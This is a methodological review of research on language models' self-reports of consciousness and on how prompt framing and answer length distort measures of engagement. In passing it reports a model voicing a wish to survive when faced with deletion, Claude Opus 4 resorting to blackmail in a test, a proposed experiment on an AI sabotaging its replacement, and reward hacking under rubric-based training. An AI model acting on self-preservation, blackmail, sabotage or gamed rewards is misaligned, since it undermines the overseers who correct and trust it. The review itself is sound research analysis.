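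| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 100 | 22 | 82 | 100 |

The history prompt keeps the form of the focusing instruction, including the orders to keep building on earlier output and to "remain disciplined", so its results show that a repetitive writing task isn't enough to produce the reports. The consciousness prompt keeps the subject but drops the loop, and its results show that the topic isn't enough either. Asking the question with no prior prompt gives the baseline rate.

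The focusing instruction tells the model to proceed "without diverting into abstract, third-person explanations", a clause that none of the controls includes. The judge's instructions assigned a 0 to any answer that engaged with the question only "at an intellectual (not first-person) level". The focusing instruction therefore discouraged a kind of answer that counted as a no, and the controls did not. Berg and colleagues tried five wordings of the instruction and got consistently high rates of yes answers, but every version includes some form of the ban. The ban doesn't force a yes, since "I have no experience" is also in the first person. A further control would ask for ideas about consciousness and forbid third-person explanations.

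Models responded to the first prompt before they saw the question, so in the experimental condition the question also followed a passage the model had written about focus and the present moment. A model that continues in the same style will tend to describe an experience. The judge saw only the question and the final answer.

Berg and colleagues do not report the length of the answers or match it between conditions. The prompts also differ in length, with 47 words in the focusing instruction, 34 in the history prompt and 22 in the one about consciousness. Scoring each answer yes or no limits the influence of answer length but does not remove it, because a single minimal description of an experience was enough for a yes, and a longer answer has more room for one. Even so, longer answers seem a poor explanation for these results, because the printed examples from Gemini 2.0 Flash under the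 focusing instruction include answers as short as "This." and "Focus.", while the denials are full sentences. Those examples may not be typical, and average word counts would settle the matter. Length is a more serious concern when models choose how much to write, as in *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026), a study of the vocabulary that models use when they examine their own processing.

The judge may also have scored some answers wrongly. It counted all 50 of Claude 4 Opus's answers to the question alone as reports of experience. Yet one of the two printed examples from that condition reads, "I cannot identify a clear subjective experience", which should have scored 0. Either the examples are unrepresentative or the judge sometimes counted uncertainty as a yes. Berg and colleagues report that the judge gave stable results when they repeated the scoring, but it could have made the same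 mistakes each time. This doubt mainly affects the Opus result, because the other models bluntly denied having experience.

### The case against role-play

The simplest explanation for these reports is that the prompt sets up a meditative scene and the model role-plays its part. Berg and colleagues argue against this mainly from a steering experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which seem to correspond to recognisable concepts. They selected features related to deception and role-play, gave the model the focusing instruction, and asked, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" If the model were role-playing when it claimed to be conscious, amplifying the role-play features should have produced more such claims. Instead, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials when the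 researchers suppressed the features and in 16% when they amplified them. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies being conscious.

They anticipated the objection that the features might have nothing to do with honesty, so they steered the same features while the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to catch common misconceptions. The model answered 44% of the questions truthfully with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. They also anticipated the objection that suppression might merely undo the training that teaches models to deny consciousness, along with other trained restraints. They found that suppression did not make the model more willing to write violent, sexual or otherwise discouraged material, and that it produced no claims of consciousness after any of the three control prompts.

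The TruthfulQA result is weaker than it looks because it compares suppressing deception with amplifying it. The gap could arise because amplification makes a model less accurate, not because suppression makes it more honest than usual. The question about consciousness also asked the model to answer "as honestly, directly, and authentically as possible", which is a cue, though it was the same in both conditions. Answer length can't have inflated the claims in this experiment, because the affirmations were brief ("Yes. I am.") and the denials were often long.

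Berg and colleagues asked the models to describe their current state in exactly five adjectives, which fixes the length of the answer. They then scored how similar the sets of adjectives were in meaning, with 1 being identical. Sets written after the focusing instruction had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.587 to 0.628 in the controls. They argue that models from three companies wouldn't converge like this if each were inventing a character. But the difference is fairly small, and the tiny p-values make it look more certain than it is, because the 9,591 pairs behind the average come from only 139 sets. The shared wording of the prompt could also explain the convergence. Typical adjectives were "focused", "present", "self-referential" and "disciplined", all of which echo the prompt. After the history prompt, which asked for an "informative text", models called themselves "informative"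 and "historical".

The other argument is that the effect carried over to new tasks. Models worked on paradoxes, such as finding a married bachelor, and then reflected on whether the puzzle caused any sense of conflict. A judge scored these reflections from 1 to 5, and the scores were highest after the focusing instruction. The instruction was still in the conversation, so a lingering cue would produce the same pattern. The top score required a "rich felt state", which a longer reflection has more room to describe. Berg and colleagues don't report length here either.

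### What the critics found

Šekrst questions whether the effect of the features shows that the models' claims are sincere. Models learned from a vast amount of human writing about inner life, and they may reproduce it without representing what they are doing as a performance. The role-play features would then play no part in the claims, so suppressing them wouldn't stop the claims. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility among their limitations. It doesn't explain why amplifying the features brought the denials back, unless the trained denials depend on those features, perhaps because a disclaiming assistant is a character too. That is plausible, but neither study tests it.

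In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) tested whether the reports are consistent. They gave a Gemini model the focusing instruction, followed by one of four questions about its experience, and repeated each question 30 times. To remove differences in style, they reduced every answer to a stance and a brief reason. They defined instability as one minus the average similarity between these summaries. Instability was 0.343 for the questions about experience, 0.192 for philosophical questions such as whether free will exists, and 0.105 for questions with a checkable answer.

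This is consistent with the model having no settled answer to report. Only the questions about experience came after the focusing instruction, so the instability could have come from the instruction or the topic. Asking the same four questions without the instruction would show how much of the variation comes from the topic. The result doesn't directly contradict the convergence on adjectives, because that finding compared conditions across seven models, while this one concerns repeated answers from a single model.

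Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested a similar instruction in a format where the model could not expand on its answer. They asked 51 questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", and recorded the probability of the single token "Yes". They also asked the same questions about humans, which Berg and colleagues had not done.

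Kaiser and Enderby then checked the answers against the models' internal activity. They trained a classifier, similar to a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether the true answer to a question was yes. Some training examples had system prompts telling the model to answer "Yes" or "No" regardless of the truth, so that the classifier would learn to distinguish the model's stated answer from the one it represents internally as true. The table shows the average probabilities of a yes before and after the self-referential prompt.

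| Model | Answer about itself | Answer about humans | Classifier's estimate for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32b | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 → 0.45 | 0.96 → 0.62 | 0.20 → 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.87 → 0.85 | 0.15 → 0.27 |

The first column shows an effect in the same direction as Berg and colleagues found, although all the averages stay below one half. Kaiser and Enderby found that a few questions account for most of the rise, including one about whether the model can attend to its own mental states. The model had been instructed to do that, so a yes to this question is hardly surprising.

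Qwen and Llama also became much less sure that humans are conscious, though a prompt about self-reference gives no reason for that. Both models' answers about humans and about themselves moved towards the middle of the scale, a pattern that questions about the model alone would not have shown. At least part of the rise in self-attribution may therefore come from the prompt making the models less certain of any answer.

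In Qwen and Llama, the classifier's estimate either barely changed or fell, so their extra yes answers don't seem to reflect a new belief. In GPT-OSS, it rose somewhat. Without the self-referential prompt, the classifier gave no clear sign that the models' denials of consciousness were untruthful, though it did flag cases in which models denied dangerous knowledge they almost certainly had. That counts against the idea that denials of consciousness are lies the models were trained to tell. But Kaiser and Enderby studied unsteered models, and the two studies used mostly different models.

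They suggest that the results can be reconciled if suppressing the deception features changes what the model represents as true. The model may come to believe it is conscious, rather than stop hiding a belief it already had. Szeider raised the same possibility about the relief tool, where a description, rather than steering, might change the belief. The model's report could then be sincere without being evidence about its ordinary state. Kaiser and Enderby propose applying truth classifiers to a model while its deception features are suppressed, to test whether its belief changes with its answer.

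## Why a fuller or more realistic prompt can draw a longer answer

Szeider's models rated their distress with a single digit, so no wording could make the rating longer. When a model writes freely, the framing can change how much it writes as well as what it writes. Prompt-induced expansion, the extra length that a prompt causes whatever the answer says, is the difference between two averages:

expansion = average length under the fuller framing − average length under the neutral framing

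In the invented study of customer complaints, the expansion was 200 − 100 = 100 words. Several mechanisms could explain why the framing had this effect, and more than one can operate in the same answer.

### More details to address

A prompt that quotes three complaints gives the model three things to comment on. When asked about its own state, the model may write a sentence on each complaint before writing about itself. This is the most ordinary explanation and probably accounts for much of the extra length, but it is hard to separate from the effect of prompt length because adding details usually makes the prompt longer too.

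To test whether more details in a prompt draw longer answers, an experimenter can keep the prompt's word count constant and vary the number of details, for example by describing one complaint at length or four briefly. If details matter, the four complaints should draw longer answers. The experimenter can also delete every sentence in the answers that mentions something from the prompt. If the remaining text is equally long under both framings, the extra details explain the difference in length.

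### Imitation of the prompt

People in conversation tend to adopt each other's vocabulary and phrasing, which linguists call accommodation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that the models adapted to their users' style more than the users adapted to theirs. This held for every language and linguistic feature in the study.

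A model that picks up a user's style might also match the length of the user's message, or it might borrow only the vocabulary and write an answer of its usual length. It is hard to tell which from real conversations, because someone who writes a long, careful message often wants a long, careful answer. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) uses a better-controlled design, in which a model completes an existing dialogue and researchers compare its turn with what a person wrote in the same context. Another test would be to add text that gives the model nothing to discuss, such as a standard legal footer. If the model imitates length, its answer should get longer even though the prompt contains no more relevant details.

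### A scene that calls for a speech

Some scenes imply a particular kind of text. In *Between Service and Self*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Fransen (2025) put ten prepared questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, half of them about the model's possible termination. The models usually treated these situations as thought experiments or explained how they could be of service. But one scenario drew all three into the story. It placed the model on an abandoned server in 2050, where a "garbage LLM collector" told the model that this would be its last conversation. The model could try once to persuade the collector to archive it, with little chance of success.

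When Fransen later asked how much the models would want the situation not to be true, ChatGPT and Gemini both answered 7, explaining that they wanted to have learned and created more. Claude answered 3. Fransen attributes the apparent drive to survive to user-friendliness and adaptation to the prompt's tone. The task itself is also a likely cause, since arguing for one's own preservation normally involves giving reasons for wanting to survive.

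Anthropic has a similar explanation for why Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test scenario. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company thinks the model did so mainly because it had learned from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. In the same article, Anthropic's researchers suggest that when an ethical dilemma falls outside what safety training covered, Claude "views the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story" and behaves as it would expect an AI in that story to behave. They were explaining misconduct, but the same process could affect answer length. Claude might write a monologue if the prompt reads like the lead-up to a condemned character's last words, but only one line if it reads like a story about a terse ship's computer.

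To test this mechanism, an experimenter could keep the facts of the scene the same and change how the collector asks for an answer. The collector might ask for the model's last words aloud, or hand it a form with a comments box. If answers are much longer in the spoken version, the kind of text the prompt implies is affecting their length.

### Conflicting information

*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that the content of added information affects answer length. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write two helpful, two irrelevant and two misleading short pieces of background for each of 6,828 multiple-choice science questions. The three types were similar in length, averaging 37.1, 34.6 and 34.1 tokens respectively. The researchers then tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, with and without a "thinking mode" that makes the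 model reason step by step before answering.

In thinking mode, responses were longest with misleading information and shortest with helpful information. Imitation of the prompt's length can't explain this order, since the helpful pieces were slightly longer than the others. The researchers suggest that the models wrote more to try to reconcile conflicting cues. Despite the extra writing, Qwen with thinking on got only 79.9% or 77.3% of questions right when the prompt included a misleading piece, compared with 96.2% of the bare questions.

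The misleading pieces contradicted a textbook explanation that the models never saw, so a model given only a misleading piece could detect a conflict only from what it had learned in training. Misleading information might also lengthen responses by making the questions harder. The study's paired conditions could separate these explanations. In thinking mode, Qwen answered 77.0% of questions correctly with two misleading pieces and 93.0% with one helpful and one misleading piece. If difficulty drives length, responses should be longer with two misleading pieces, but if the model writes more to reconcile contradictory statements in the prompt, they should be longer with the mixed pair.

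Much of the extra text was presumably step-by-step reasoning, which a self-report study may not count. But a similar conflict can easily arise in such a study. For example, a researcher might tell a chatbot in the prompt that it has had an exhausting day, although it was trained to deny having feelings. The chatbot may then write a paragraph that accepts the story, qualifies it and explains what kind of system it is, whereas it would have answered a neutral question with a one-line denial.

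### Training that rewarded length

In preference training, a network called a reward model predicts which of two answers people will choose. If people tend to choose the longer one, the reward model scores longer answers more highly and the language model learns to write more. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that models' rewards rose during training largely because their answers grew longer, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from preference training.

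That result concerns older open models. Developers have since had three years to correct the bias, and some evaluators now adjust for length, as the analysis of the French voting site did. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the bias remains in commercial models, because companies rarely publish their reward models. The default answers of more recent models still contained unnecessary text. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) found that instructions in the prompt generally shortened the answers of almost all the models tested. In most cases, the shorter answers also scored higher on F1, which here measures how well an answer matches a reference answer. Part of that gain comes from F1 itself, which penalises extra words even when they are true and useful.

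A preference for length can explain expansion only if it is stronger for some prompts than for others. If training adds 50 words to every answer, the difference in length between the two framings stays the same. The preference may vary because people reward a long reply to a detailed message but find the same reply to a short question tiresome. Researchers could test this by sending both framings to the same model before and after preference training. If the gap in length widens, the training contributed to the expansion.

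### What changes when a prompt becomes realistic

Researchers have good reasons to want realistic framings. A model may recognise a bare question as a test and answer differently as a result. A short description of a situation also leaves out what the model might have in the situation itself, such as tools to use, files to read and an action to take. What a model writes about a hypothetical refund request may be a poor guide to what it does with a real one.

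Making a prompt more realistic usually changes more than one thing. In the complaints study, the realistic framing adds a company name, customers with something at stake, the emotional language of the quoted complaints and many words. It may also change the form of address by using "you" for the model handling the queue. Each change could affect answer length through a different mechanism.

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with texts for human readers in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*. They asked eight language models to make short arguments more emotional. Adding an anecdote or a mental picture tended to make the arguments longer, whereas choosing more loaded words changed only individual words. The models increased the emotional appeal in 94% of cases, but in 74% people perceived an emotion other than the one requested. A prompt labelled "fearful" may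 therefore be longer than the original and seem sad to readers.

Emotional wording alone may have little effect. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence of five to eight words, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", before questions from six standard tests. Accuracy usually changed only slightly, although the effects varied more on questions about social situations. On a set of school mathematics problems, the added sentence never changed accuracy by more than 1.8 percentage points in any of four models, whereas paraphrasing the problem lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. The researchers did not measure answer length, and they note that open-ended writing might respond more strongly. Still, the comparison suggests that when an experimenter creates an emotional framing by rewriting the whole prompt, the rewriting may matter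 more than the emotion.

To test which feature of the server scenario led models to engage with it, Fransen wrote a weak and a strong version of each of three features. He ran each version five times and recorded whether the model engaged with the scene directly or treated it as hypothetical. All three models engaged when the language was direct but not when it was indirect. A more clearly defined character had the same effect on ChatGPT and Gemini but not on Claude. Raising the urgency changed nothing, but ChatGPT and Gemini already engaged with the milder version, so the test could not have shown an increase for them.

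The direct and indirect versions also differ in who speaks and how blunt the threat is. In the direct version, the collector speaks in the first person and has come "to wipe you off this server". In the indirect version, a narrator describes the collector and asks which option the model would prefer. The speaker's presence and the blunter threat could both explain why the direct prompt drew more engagement. Prompt length can't, because the direct prompt is shorter, at 54 words against 77.

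### Phrases that assert realism

A simpler approach is to leave the scenario unchanged and add a short statement that it is real. *Participation or Observation* (Wyatt, 2026) did this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police question two accomplices separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but they both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Wyatt built 282 system prompts from short phrases and collected 31,638 answers from one model, Qwen 2.5 14B. Each answer contained a decision and an explanation.

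Some of the phrases assert that the situation is real. The table shows how often the model confessed when each was present.

| Phrase in the system prompt | Confessed |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 35% |
| "This is real life" | 13% |
| "This is not a game" | 18% |
| "This is happening to you" | 32% |
| "This is not hypothetical" | 51% |
| "This is not a thought experiment" | 57% |
| "Your decision has real consequences" | 61% |
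| "This is happening right now" | 67% |
| "This affects you directly" | 85% |

"This is real life" more than halved the confession rate, and "This affects you directly" more than doubled it. If these phrases all simply increased realism, they should have moved the decision in the same direction. The percentages don't completely isolate the effect of each phrase, because Wyatt combined them. "This is real life", "This is not a game" and "You are human" each appear in nearly half of the system prompts, and at least 62 prompts contain more than one of the three. The other phrases may therefore have contributed to the 13%.

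Wyatt also scored whether each explanation read like the reasoning of a participant or of an observer. Words such as "we", "trust" and "prison" counted as participant markers, and phrases such as "dominant strategy" and "a rational agent" as observer markers. The score for each of three groups of markers was

score = (participant markers − observer markers) / (participant markers + observer markers)

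and the overall score was the average of the three. Answers with higher scores were less likely to confess (r = −0.54). An explanation with six participant markers and two observer markers scores 0.5, as does one twice as long with twelve and four. So if a phrase had merely made the model write more of the same, the score would not have moved. Wyatt does not report how long the answers were, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether asserting realism also lengthens them.

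### Is the dramatic version or the dry one more realistic?

In the post *Are Misaligned LLMs Acting Out Sci-Fi Stories?*, Mark Keavney asks whether models misbehave in tests because they have read so much fiction about rogue AI, and he proposes an experiment. The model would read about an AI system that learns it will be replaced by a newer one with different values. Half of the prompts would use the dramatic language of a science-fiction story and half would use mundane language. Each prompt would end with a request for either a science-fiction story or a realistic prediction of what happens next. The experiment would measure how often the AI system misbehaves in the response, for example by sabotaging its replacement.

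Crossing the two factors separates the effect of the prompt's style from the effect of the kind of text requested. If dramatic language led to more misbehaviour even in the predictions, a story's style would have affected a task that wasn't fiction. But the dramatic wording is labelled "story framing" and the mundane wording "realistic framing", and those labels are open to dispute.

Test scenarios often resemble fiction. A reader of *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, a shorter version of the proposal, pointed to an existing critique of Anthropic's blackmail test as "too story-like and fake". But real people also have names and personal troubles, and they use colourful language, especially when they are about to lose something. Removing these details makes a scenario less like fiction, but also less like a real email thread. Neither version is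 entirely realistic, so an experimenter needs to say which features of real use a framing is supposed to reproduce.

Length also complicates the comparison between stories and predictions, because a request for a story will probably draw a longer text, which leaves more room for an act of sabotage. Comparing dramatic and mundane wording within the predictions is safer because both prompts ask for a prediction, but the dramatic prompt might still draw a longer one.

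### Framings that shorten answers

A more emotional or more considerate prompt doesn't always draw a longer answer. In *Prompt Sentiment*, Gandhi and Gandhi (2025) rewrote 500 prompts in positive, neutral and negative tones and sent them to five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Compared with neutral wording, positive wording drew essays and blog posts that were 8.1% longer, and negative wording drew responses that were 17.6% shorter. They give no margin of error. Their examples also suggest that the rewriting changed more than the tone. "Discuss economic policies in 2024" allows a survey of the subject, while "Why are 2024 policies failing?" covers only one side of it and may need a shorter answer because it is narrower.

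The evidence on politeness is mixed. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) classified prompts by their wording and found that polite ones drew answers about 14 tokens (roughly ten words) shorter. The reduction was slightly larger for prompts containing "please" or "thank you" than for those with an implicit courtesy such as "could you". But *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites an experiment by Sato in which polite prompts drew more detailed answers than direct ones. The two findings may concern different tasks, since people who write "please" may also tend to ask for different things. A difference of ten words would matter little in an answer of several hundred.

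A vivid scene can also make a model decline to take part. Fransen told Claude that its last remaining server was within reach of someone holding a glass of water. Claude replied that it couldn't meaningfully discuss hypothetical scenarios about its servers and offered to help with something else. A refusal like this can be much shorter than the answer to a neutral question, so if a framing causes refusals in some runs and long speeches in others, the average length may hardly change.

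None of these experiments varies realism alone and compares the length of the answers. Wyatt's comes closest, because it keeps the scenario the same and asserts its reality in phrases of only a few words. An easy first test would be to count the words in those 31,638 explanations, preferably for the prompts that contain a single phrase. An active control with irrelevant phrases of the same length would show whether any difference came from the claim that the situation is real.

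## How answer length enters each measure of engagement

Engagement is how fully an answer deals with the question about the model itself. Most measures of it would change if an answer doubled in length with the same mix of words, but Wyatt's participant score would not. The table shows what happens to six measures when an answer grows from 100 words to 200 and nothing else changes. L is the answer's length in words, and p is the chance that any given word begins a marker.

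| Measure | Formula | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | L | 100 | 200 |
| Expected marker count (p = 0.02) | p × L | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of at least one marker (p = 0.005) | 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ | 39% | 63% |
| Marker rate per 100 words (p = 0.02) | 100 × markers / L | 2 | 2 |
| Type-token ratio | distinct words / L | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Moving-average type-token ratio | average over windows of fixed size | about the same | about the same |

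### Counts and yes-or-no verdicts

If a study defines engagement as word count, expansion and engagement are the same number, and no analysis of that number can separate them.

A marker count is less obviously a measure of length, but its expected value is just rate times length. How large the artefact looks depends on how common the marker is. If markers occur independently, the variance of the count is roughly p × L, so for answers of lengths L₁ and L₂

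d ≈ p(L₂ − L₁) / √(p(L₁ + L₂) / 2)

Lengthening answers from 100 to 200 words raises the marker count by d ≈ 1.2 if markers appear twice per 100 words, but by only 0.6 if they appear once per 200 words. With a longer list of markers, more words count as matches, so a researcher who adopts one to be thorough will get a larger spurious effect.

Recording only whether an answer contains a marker still favors longer answers. If each word independently has probability p of beginning a marker, an answer of L words has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ of containing at least one. Length has the largest effect when the share of answers with a marker is near 50%. If half of the short answers contain a marker, doubling the length raises the share to 75%, but if only 1% do, it rises to about 2%. A judge model's yes-or-no verdict can vary with length in the same way.

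The formula can also show when length is a poor explanation. In the study by Berg and colleagues, GPT-4o reported experience in none of 50 control trials and in all 50 trials after the focusing instruction. Even if the true rates were as close as 6% and 94%, neither result would be very surprising. For length alone to raise the rate from 6% to 94%, the answers would have to be about 45 times as long.

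All of this assumes that every word has the same chance of beginning a marker, regardless of context, but words in real text cluster. Labbé, Labbé and Savoy (2026), in *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?*, used random draws from a transcript to predict how many distinct words a speaker would have used by each point in a debate. For Donald Trump in the first 2024 presidential debate, the prediction was more than 10% too high around the middle, because words cluster by topic. Names of countries, for instance, turn up when the subject is foreign policy.

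Markers probably cluster too. If they always came in pairs, at the same average rate as in the table, the chance of at least one would be 22% at 100 words and 39% at 200. These chances are lower than those in the table, but they still rise with length. The formula fails altogether if the first sentence fixes whether the answer will affirm or deny an experience, because a flat denial is still a denial at 400 words.

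### Vocabulary diversity moves the other way

Some researchers take a varied vocabulary as a sign of engagement. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of distinct words (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). Tokens here are whole words, not the word pieces that a language model processes. In an example from Labbé and colleagues, "I saw a man with a saw" has seven tokens and five types, so the ratio is 5/7, or 0.71.

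The ratio falls as a text grows, because common words keep recurring while new ones become rarer. A common approximation is

distinct words = K × Lᵇ

where K and b are constants and b is below 1. Dividing by L gives a ratio of K × Lᵇ⁻¹. If b = 0.7, doubling the length multiplies the ratio by 2 to the power −0.3, which is 0.81, a fall of about 19%. The value 0.7 is only an assumption, and Labbé and colleagues doubt that vocabulary growth follows any simple law. But the direction is reliable, and it is the opposite of what happens to marker counts. Someone who took both measures at face value could report that a realistic framing made a model more emotional and less articulate, when all it did was draw a longer answer.

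The ratio of distinct words to total words tends to fall as a text gets longer, so length can't explain a higher ratio in the longer texts. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) compared 120 texts by language models with 240 by people. The models' texts averaged 466 words, of which 249 were distinct, while the people's averaged 273 words, of which 131 were distinct. The ratio was therefore about 0.53 for the models and 0.48 for the people.

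The usual repair is the moving-average type-token ratio. For a window of 100 words, the software calculates the ratio for words 1 to 100, then for words 2 to 101, and so on to the end, and averages the results. Every ratio then comes from the same amount of text. The models in that comparison stayed ahead on the moving average, at 43.0 against 38.5. (These figures appear to be distinct words per window, not ratios.)

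The window can't be longer than the shortest answer, and scores from different window sizes aren't comparable. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a study of model-written text in English and Czech, used a 100-word window to accommodate shorter texts. *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* (2026) could use a 500-word window because it studied a body of scripture.

Another way to correct for length is the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity, the average number of words it takes for the type-token ratio to fall to 0.72, calculated forwards and backwards through the text. It is unstable for very short texts, so *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that play patients with depression, left out conversations in which the patient produced fewer than 100 tokens. In a self-report study, the same rule could exclude mostly neutral-framing answers, since those tend to be shorter.

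The moving average also misses some repetition. If someone pastes a 100-word answer in twice, the plain ratio halves, but the 100-word moving average doesn't change, because every window contains the same 100 words in a rotated order. A model could therefore pad its answer by repeating itself a paragraph later without lowering its score on this measure.

### What a marker rate leaves uncorrected

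Dividing the marker count by the answer's length removes the effect of length only if markers occur evenly throughout the answer. Openings and closings often serve a different purpose from the middle, so their marker rates may differ. Suppose every answer opens with 40 words that contain two markers and then continues at one marker per 100 words. A 100-word answer has an expected rate of 2.6 markers per 100 words, and a 200-word answer has 1.8. The rate falls by almost a third, although the opening and the marker rate after it are the same in both answers.

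The opposite case is more misleading. Suppose the 40-word opening is a disclaimer with no markers, as it might be in a chatbot trained to deny having feelings, and the rest of the answer has three markers per 100 words. Lengthening the answer from 100 to 200 words then raises the overall rate from 1.8 to 2.4 per 100 words. Because the researcher has already divided by length, the rise looks like a real effect. Calculating the rate for each 50-word stretch would reveal both patterns.

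Short answers also make rates unstable. If markers occur independently at an average of 2 per 100 words, the standard deviation of the rate is about 1.4 for 100-word answers and 2.8 for 25-word answers. The way researchers average the rates can then matter more than the framing. If one answer has one marker in 10 words and another has one in 190, the average of the two rates is 5.3 per 100 words, but dividing total markers by total words gives 1.0.

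Padding can also hide a real increase. Suppose a model's answer under the neutral framing has two markers in 100 words. Under the realistic framing, the model describes four aspects of its state, using four markers in 130 words, then summarises the customers' complaints in another 120. The marker count doubles, but the rate falls from 2 to 1.6 per 100 words because the summary adds length without adding markers. Within the passage about the model's own state, the rate rises to 3.1. Researchers therefore need to state in advance whether they are measuring the amount of self-description or its share of the answer.

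### Judge models

Measurements of how judge models respond to length disagree, and no formula predicts the response. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judge models compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. When a judge picked a winner, it chose the longer summary 74% of the time, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. The researchers then had the summarising models rewrite each summary until it was close to a set length. The average gap shrank to about one word, and the longer summary won 57% of the time. Part of the drop from 74% to 57% may be due to changes in content, because a summary that loses words may also lose facts.

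*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no preference for length among 21 judge models. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict stayed below 0.011, which is surprisingly low even for fair judges, since a fuller answer is often a better one. The study used only one set of judging instructions, so the result may not hold for other instructions.

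*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separated padding from content using 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called each pair a tie. The score was the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12, though with 50 pairs the true values of those last two could easily be zero. On 25 further pairs that set a complete answer against a truncated one, every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so the judges that favored padding could evidently still notice missing content.

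These judges are no longer the newest models, and none was rating self-reports. The differences in bias between them are a good reason not to borrow an estimate from another study. A researcher can instead pad a sample of the actual answers with sentences irrelevant to the model's state and check whether the judge's verdicts change.

### Rubrics and the clinical benchmark

A rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria, which for a self-report might be whether the answer names a specific state and whether it explains what caused that state. The chance of meeting each criterion tends to rise with length, much like the chance of including at least one marker, because a longer answer has more opportunities to meet it.

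*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a model as it trained on rubric scores. Its responses grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and longer responses met more of the criteria that required something to be present. Length had essentially no relation to whether responses met criteria that required something to be absent. Longer responses would be expected to fail those more often, since they have more chances to include the forbidden content, but perhaps that content was too rare for the difference to show. The evidence is correlational, but it suggests that longer responses most easily raise scores on a rubric made up entirely of things to include.

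A correlation between length and score doesn't prove that a judge is biased. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges tended to give longer answers to the same question higher scores, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But of two models that wrote answers, the one averaging about 520 characters per answer scored 0.868 and the one averaging about 230 scored 0.875. The judges seem to have rewarded answers for the criteria they covered. Longer answers to a given question tended to cover more criteria, but one model covered the same criteria in fewer words.

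The most useful experiment here varied the requested level of detail while keeping the questions and the rubric the same. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave two models 406 medical cases under three prompts. One prompt asked the model to interpret the report "concisely but completely", another asked it to interpret the report, and the third asked for a detailed interpretation. All the material was in Chinese, so the lengths are in Chinese characters.

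| Model | Median length, concise prompt | Median length, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 505.5 | 1,904.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 823.5 | 2,518.5 |

Scores rose with answer length in both models. The score was the share of rubric points earned, from 0 to 1, with zero for any answer that contained a safety-critical error. A longer answer can earn more points but also has more room for such an error. The net effect was an increase of 0.058 per 1,000 characters. At that rate, the extra 1,399 characters from DeepSeek-V4-Pro would add about 0.08.

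Zhao and colleagues warn that this slope mixes the effects of length and content, because the instruction changed both. Someone who asks for a detailed interpretation is asking for more findings as well as more words. The experiment shows how much a few words in a prompt can change a rubric score, but not how much of that change comes from length.

Adjusting the scores of ten models for length didn't change their ranking on real laboratory reports. On the simpler written scenarios the ranking changed a little, with a different model taking second place. These results are reassuring for ranking models, since large differences between models can outweigh differences in length. A self-report study usually compares one model with itself under two framings, and its whole finding could be a difference of 0.08, so the results are less reassuring there.

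### When word count is a fair measure

People who care about a question often write more about it, so word count has some merit as a measure of engagement. Some of the better human evidence comes from *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues, 2026), in which 473 adults thought aloud in writing about two dilemmas. In one, a friend forwards alarming reviews of a restaurant three hours before a birthday dinner there. In the other, an online doctor warns against a medication that the participant's own doctor has prescribed. Participants also answered four trick questions that each have a tempting wrong answer, a standard way to measure how readily someone reflects on a first impression.

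More reflective people wrote more, by about 16 words for each trick question they got right. But the correlation was only r = .179, so reflection accounted for about 3% of the variation in length. An older set of trick questions also predicted word count, by about 20 words per correct answer, but unlike the new set, it did not predict worry or planned checks. Word count seems to depend on something broader than reflection on these dilemmas, perhaps general ability or willingness to do the task properly.

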